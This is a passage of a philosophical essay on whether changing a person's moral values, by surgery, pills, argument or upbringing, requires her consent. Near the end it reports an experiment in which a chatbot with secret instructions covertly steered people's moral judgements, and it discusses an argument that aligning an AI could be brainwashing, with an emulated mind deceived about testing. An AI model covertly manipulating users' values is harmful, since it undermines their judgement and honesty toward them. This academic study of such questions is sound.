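Nora can be competent to decide about her own treatment even if she cannot tell right from wrong. She has to understand what the surgeons will do, what could go wrong and what will happen if she declines, and callous people understand such things as well as anyone.

It is harder to say whether she can know what the change will be. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul discusses choices that change the person who makes them. She imagines that you have a single chance to become a vampire. Your friends have all done it and say life as a vampire is marvellous, though they can't explain it to anyone who hasn't tried. You can't decide by picturing what it would be like, because you have no idea. Becoming a vampire would also change what you want. Drinking blood disgusts you now, but you would come to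 delight in it. Paul thinks ordinary decisions can have this structure, including the decision to have a first child.

Before the operation, Nora can learn that she will spend some of her evenings next door and sleep badly when the neighbour is ill, but if she has never cared about anyone, she cannot learn what caring is like. That does not seem to invalidate her consent, since otherwise nobody could agree to become a parent. The change in what she wants is a bigger problem. She would now count those evenings as a loss, but afterwards she will count them among the best of the week, so whether the operation is worthwhile depends on whether she judges it by her present values or her later ones. The vampires' enthusiasm doesn't help, for the same reason that her own gratitude didn't. Paul suggests that people can make such a choice according to whether they want to discover who they would become.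 If Nora agrees out of curiosity, she consents without judging that it is better to care about people than not to.

In *Aspiration* (2018), Agnes Callard thinks that people seldom acquire values by a single decision. She describes a student who takes a music appreciation class. The student does not love classical music yet, but she suspects that there is something in it she can't hear, and she wants to become someone who can. Callard calls the student's reasons "proleptic" because they anticipate a value that the student does not yet fully grasp. The student grasps more of it as she listens, and if she succeeds, the new value is partly her own achievement.

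Nora might start out like this student. After stepping over her neighbour on the stairs for the third time, she may suspect that other people see something she misses, and so ask for the operation. But the student hears a little more each week and can use that to judge whether the class is worth continuing. Nora is asleep while her values change, so she can't make that kind of judgement along the way. Her consent shows that she wanted better values, which is to her credit, but she did not learn their worth by working towards them.

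### Ulysses contracts

Psychiatric patients sometimes agree in advance to treatment they expect to refuse when the time comes. A man who has had several psychotic episodes may sign a directive while he is well, asking his doctors to treat him during the next episode whatever he says then. Such directives are called Ulysses contracts, after the hero who had his sailors tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas so that he could hear the Sirens sing and survive.

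Schermer and Focquaert (2015), in *Moral Enhancement*, explain why these contracts are acceptable by distinguishing two meanings of autonomy, the right to make one's own choices, whatever one's reasons, and the ability to govern oneself by one's own convictions and plans. Treating the man against his will may restore his ability, but it still infringes his right. They think the infringement is justified because he consented while mentally competent and the doctors act when illness has taken his competence away.

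Nora's agreement also comes before the treatment, but her later self understands more than the self who agreed. Suppose she signs a clause telling the neuroscientists to ignore any later request to undo the operation. Within a month she finds other people's pain unbearable and begs them to reverse the operation. The psychiatric model gives them no ground for ignoring her, because she isn't ill and hasn't lost any ability she had when she signed. They cannot appeal to the authority of her earlier self, though they may have a different reason to refuse, since reversing the operation would make a decent person callous.

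Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) describes a case in which an earlier self does seem to have some authority without being more competent. A young Russian nobleman, who will inherit large estates in several years, plans to give the land to the peasants. He fears that his ideals will fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically. Only his wife can revoke it, and he makes her promise not to, even if he later asks her to. In middle age, he does ask. Parfit thinks that she might feel bound to the young man she married, and that his older self cannot release her from the promise. Nora's case is different because she would be giving up her values, whereas the Russian was protecting his. If earlier selves have authority because they are entitled to see their own ideals carried out, the callous Nora's ideals give the neuroscientists no reason to keep her kind.

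### Smith's pill

Douglas gives a simpler case of consent, meant as a counterexample to the view that it would always be wrong for people to use biomedical means to improve themselves. It rests on five assumptions. Smith can take a pill that will probably give him better motives. Without it, he will have some bad motives. The pill works by weakening certain emotions, and its only other effects follow from the change in his motives. Smith is free to take it or not, and he will decide for the best possible reasons. Douglas suggests that the pill might weaken emotions such as a strong aversion to a racial group or an impulse to violence. Such feelings are bad motives in themselves, and they also interfere with good ones. For example, an aversion that a man does not notice may bias him when he is trying to weigh two people's claims fairly.

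Douglas concludes that it would probably be permissible for Smith to take the pill. Someone in Smith's position who could get the same result through reflection and effort would clearly have a reason to do so, and Smith seems to have the same reason. It may be better to improve oneself by effort, but Smith can only choose whether to take the pill, and he may well feel more inclined to work on himself in other ways after taking it. One objection is that the pill would reduce his freedom to act badly. Douglas answers that it suppresses the mechanisms that produce the aversion, and so leaves Smith's real self freer than before.

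*Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (Lara, 2021) argues that consent does not remove the problem with treatments that act directly on the nervous system. In Lara's view, people govern their own lives only if they identify with their values after considering them rationally to some extent, and have the self-control to act on them. Direct treatment bypasses this reasoning, so even a willing patient is a "passive recipient", a phrase Lara takes from G. Owen Schaefer. Someone in therapy or a class, by contrast, can think about the changes as they happen, accept some of them, and stop if they don't like where the changes are leading. Lara also thinks that people should be able to fit changes in their character into their life stories. Some patients with electrodes implanted in their brains have difficulty adjusting to their new selves, and a few become depressed.

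The charge of passivity is weak in Smith's case. He is passive while the pill works, as anybody is under an anaesthetic, but he thought about his aversion before he took it and can think more clearly about other people afterwards. Lara's objections to such proposals are mainly practical. He doubts that anyone will soon be able to adjust emotions so finely, and fears that a drug against aggression would also leave people unable to be angry at a serious injustice. Lara may well be right, but Douglas assumes that the pill has no such effects, so the argument applies to real drugs rather than to Smith's pill.

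A drug could also give people a chance to withdraw, as therapy and teaching do. The lawyer Elizabeth Shaw, in the comment that Schermer and Focquaert answer, imagines a drug that strengthens empathy slightly with each weekly injection, and the patient can stop at any point. By contrast, a reckless driver may hear one talk by a crash victim and never drive recklessly again. He had no chance to accept only part of the change, yet no one worries about his autonomy.

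Weekly injections would let Nora consent in stages, knowing a little more each time about what she was agreeing to. But the third injection might make her want the fourth. Her repeated consent is therefore less reassuring than it seems, unless she can stop for a few months, consider whether she likes what is happening to her, and consult some people who have had no injections.

Lara's complaint has more force against Nora's operation, even though she consents to it, than against Smith's pill. Smith had already concluded that his aversion was bad, and the pill helps him live by that conclusion. Nora considers only whether to have the operation, and asks the neuroscientists to supply the conclusions. Schermer and Focquaert would probably distinguish the two cases, because they hold that moral beliefs should change through moral reasoning, whereas people may choose to strengthen their empathy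 or self-control by passive means. On their view, Nora would do better to have her empathy strengthened and then make up her own mind about the neighbour, which seems sensible. If she ignores this advice, she misses a chance to work something out for herself, but it is hard to see how the neuroscientists wrong her by doing what she asked.

### Arguments nobody asked for

Hardly anyone believes that the acquaintance in the taught case wronged Nora by changing her values, even though she never asked for a moral education. If changing someone's values always required prior consent, people would need permission before disagreeing with each other about anything important, and Nora could not give informed permission for an argument without first hearing it.

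The acquaintance's argument can change Nora's values only if Nora accepts what she says, but accepting a claim differs from consenting to be changed. Shaw describes a person who believes that a course of action is both profitable and right, and who becomes convinced in discussion that it is wrong. The person may wish she had never had the conversation, but she cannot stop believing the conclusion just because it is inconvenient. Shaw does not think this makes her any less autonomous, since she could have resisted the conclusion if, by her own moral reasoning, she had found the grounds unpersuasive. A direct intervention gives the person no reasons, so in Shaw's view it respects her only if she both consents beforehand and endorses the result.

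Kelters (2022), in *Understanding the Ethics of Changing Moral Dispositions*, builds a theory on the difference that reasons make. He imagines two people, Annie and Bernard, who each give a tenth of their income to charity and think they ought to give a fifth. Annie watches accurate news reports about the people her money would help. She learns nothing new, but the reports move her, and she starts giving a fifth. Bernard listens to a charismatic crowd chanting "yay charity!" until he gives a fifth too. The two changes are equally effective and lasting, but Kelters thinks there is something a little worse about Bernard's.

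Both of them wanted to change and chose how to do it, so consent cannot explain the difference. Kelters explains it with his rationalizability requirement. An influence changes someone's moral dispositions legitimately only if it shows her a reason for the change and that reason produces the change. The influence may work through her emotions, as the news reports do, as long as the emotions connect her to the reason. The requirement matters more when the dispositions are important, many people are affected, and the method is very effective. Other considerations can outweigh it, so Kelters could be glad on balance that Bernard went to hear the crowd.

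Bernard has arguably done nothing even slightly regrettable. He decided for good reasons to give more, and used the crowd to help himself do it, much as a runner plays loud music to get up a hill. Smith's pill is similar. But the requirement explains the taught case well. When the acquaintance points out that the neighbour is in pain, and this makes Nora more willing to help him, a reason for the change has produced it, and it does not matter that Nora never asked to hear it. If Nora starts helping only because she admires the acquaintance, her admiration is no reason to help the neighbour, and to that extent the influence is less legitimate. We cannot distinguish these cases by whether Nora consented, because she agreed to neither influence.

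The secret operation fails the requirement. The neighbour's pain is a reason for Nora to care about him, and in the full case she now grasps that reason, but she changed because of the surgery, not because of the pain. Kelters defines one kind of brainwashing as changing a person's moral dispositions by something other than showing them relevant reasons. He applies this only to how people are disposed to act and leaves changes in what they think they ought to do to the theory of knowledge, so his account covers only half of what the neuroscientists did. But his idea extends naturally to the other half, since it seems at least as important that people form their moral beliefs in response to reasons.

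The consented operation fails the requirement for the same reason, but the requirement leaves out whether the person was wronged. According to Kelters, it "counts for nothing" whether a person, her enemy or an accident causes the change. One of his characters starts helping an escaped slave because a cosmic ray has struck her brain, and her change is as defective as if a surgeon had done it. He may be right about the change, but the cosmic ray did not wrong her, whereas the neuroscientists wronged Nora by operating in secret. Locking Nora in a lecture hall and convincing her with excellent arguments would have met the requirement and still wronged her. The requirement therefore explains why the acquaintance could go ahead without asking, while Nora's consent explains why the same operation wrongs her in one case and not in the other. The neuroscientists needed her consent because they were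 not going to give her any reasons that she could reject.

The taught case also assumes that talking to someone engages her judgement, and a recent experiment gives some reason for caution. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate how immoral eight acts were, from 1 to 9, such as a manager's promoting a relative who is bad at her job. After rating each act, the participant talked to a chatbot for five minutes. Four of the conversations were about the act, and the chatbot had secret instructions to lower any rating above 5 and raise any below it. The other four were about neutral subjects. Among the 47 people who returned two weeks later, the average of the ratings the chatbot tried to lower fell from 7.48 to 6.98 straight after the conversation, and was 6.81 at the end. Only 26 of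 them had also given ratings that it tried to raise, and the average of those rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and then 4.67. Ratings after the neutral chats did not change significantly. The lasting effect is less certain than the immediate one, because extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle anyway, and the researchers could not clearly separate this drift from the chatbot's effect over the two weeks for the ratings it tried to raise. They infer that participants did not notice the attempt because they rated the persuasive and neutral chatbots as equally likeable and convincing. This is weak evidence, as the researchers do not report asking anyone directly. The experiment also does not show that the chatbot bypassed anyone's judgement. It was told to bring up relevant considerations, such as the pressure the wrongdoer was under or whether the harm was reversible, and the participants may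 have weighed them sensibly. But it chose those considerations to move each person away from her initial rating, and concealed that it was doing so. Kelters's requirement does not obviously rule this out, since each consideration was a reason. If Nora's acquaintance chose her arguments in the same way, Nora could assess every one of them without knowing that the arguments for the other side had been left out.

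### Children

Parents give their children values, or change the ones they have, long before the children can consent. In *Is It Morally Permissible for Parents to Attempt to Convince Their Children*, Hohl (2025) sets out and replies to Matthew Clayton's view that parents should stay neutral on matters about which reasonable people disagree, such as religion. Clayton argues that a child who grows up to reject her parents' view would have reason to object that they had decided for her without her consent. He is concerned more with why parents act than with what they do. For example, two families may both give their children meat, one for a balanced diet and the other to raise committed meat-eaters. In his view, only the second family decides the question for the child.

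Clayton asks whether the grown child *could* reasonably object to her upbringing, not whether she approves of it. A daughter brought up to be devout will probably be grateful for her faith, and if gratitude were enough, the most thorough upbringing would be the easiest to justify. Her upbringing can determine how she feels, but not whether an objection would be reasonable.

To support his view, Clayton compares children to patients in a coma. A surgeon who thinks a comatose woman would look better with a different nose should wait until she wakes up and ask her, and parents should likewise wait until their children can judge for themselves. Hohl answers that children are awake and form values while their reason is still developing. They start asking "why" at two or three, and they may want to know about the nature of God by the age of five. Hohl concludes that parents can try to convince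 them without imposing anything.

Hohl's central distinction is between influencing a child and trying to *control* what she comes to believe. Parents who respect this distinction encourage questions, tell the truth, do not punish disagreement, do not make the child pretend to agree, and treat other people's values with respect. Hohl adds that, because children depend so heavily on their parents, parents must ensure that other people also have a significant influence on them that the parents do not control. These conditions rule out many practices that most people now accept, including religious schooling that aims at belief.

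Hohl's reply is convincing for a child of eight but less so for a child of two, who learns to say grace before she knows what it means. Hohl concedes that this kind of conditioning is wrong. None of Hohl's conditions requires consent. The acquaintance in the taught case meets them if she is honest and doesn't sulk when Nora disagrees with her. The conditions also cover a case that Kelters's requirement misses. A father who gives his daughter excellent reasons for his religion, but stops her pocket money when she doubts them, is still trying to control her.

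Clayton's advice to wait doesn't help if the mind has no values yet and will get them only from the process that needs consent. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that training an AI system to share human goals could be wrongful brainwashing if the system's interests matter morally. They imagine a company that assembles Emma, a computer emulation of a human brain, from scans of thousands of volunteers. At first Emma is too incoherent to have beliefs or desires. Later, when she starts to believe that it would be wrong for humans to dominate AI systems, the company deletes the belief. The company might ask for her consent, but the training shapes what she will consent to and has to begin before she can consent to anything, which Bradley and Saad call a "start-up problem". Informed consent would also be hard to obtain later, because the company deceives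 her about whether it is still testing her. Young children have a start-up problem too, but we still think people may raise them. Emma's case is more disturbing because the company keeps changing her values after she has begun to form convictions, and erases the ones it dislikes instead of answering them.

Neither Clayton nor Hohl would ask parents to be neutral about the values Nora acquires. Both allow parents to teach the core of morality, which surely includes helping an injured man on the stairs. The neuroscientists still needed her permission, because Clayton's comparison with a coma patient fits Nora much better than it fits children. She really was asleep, she already had a view about what sort of person to be, and the neuroscientists could have waited until morning to ask her.
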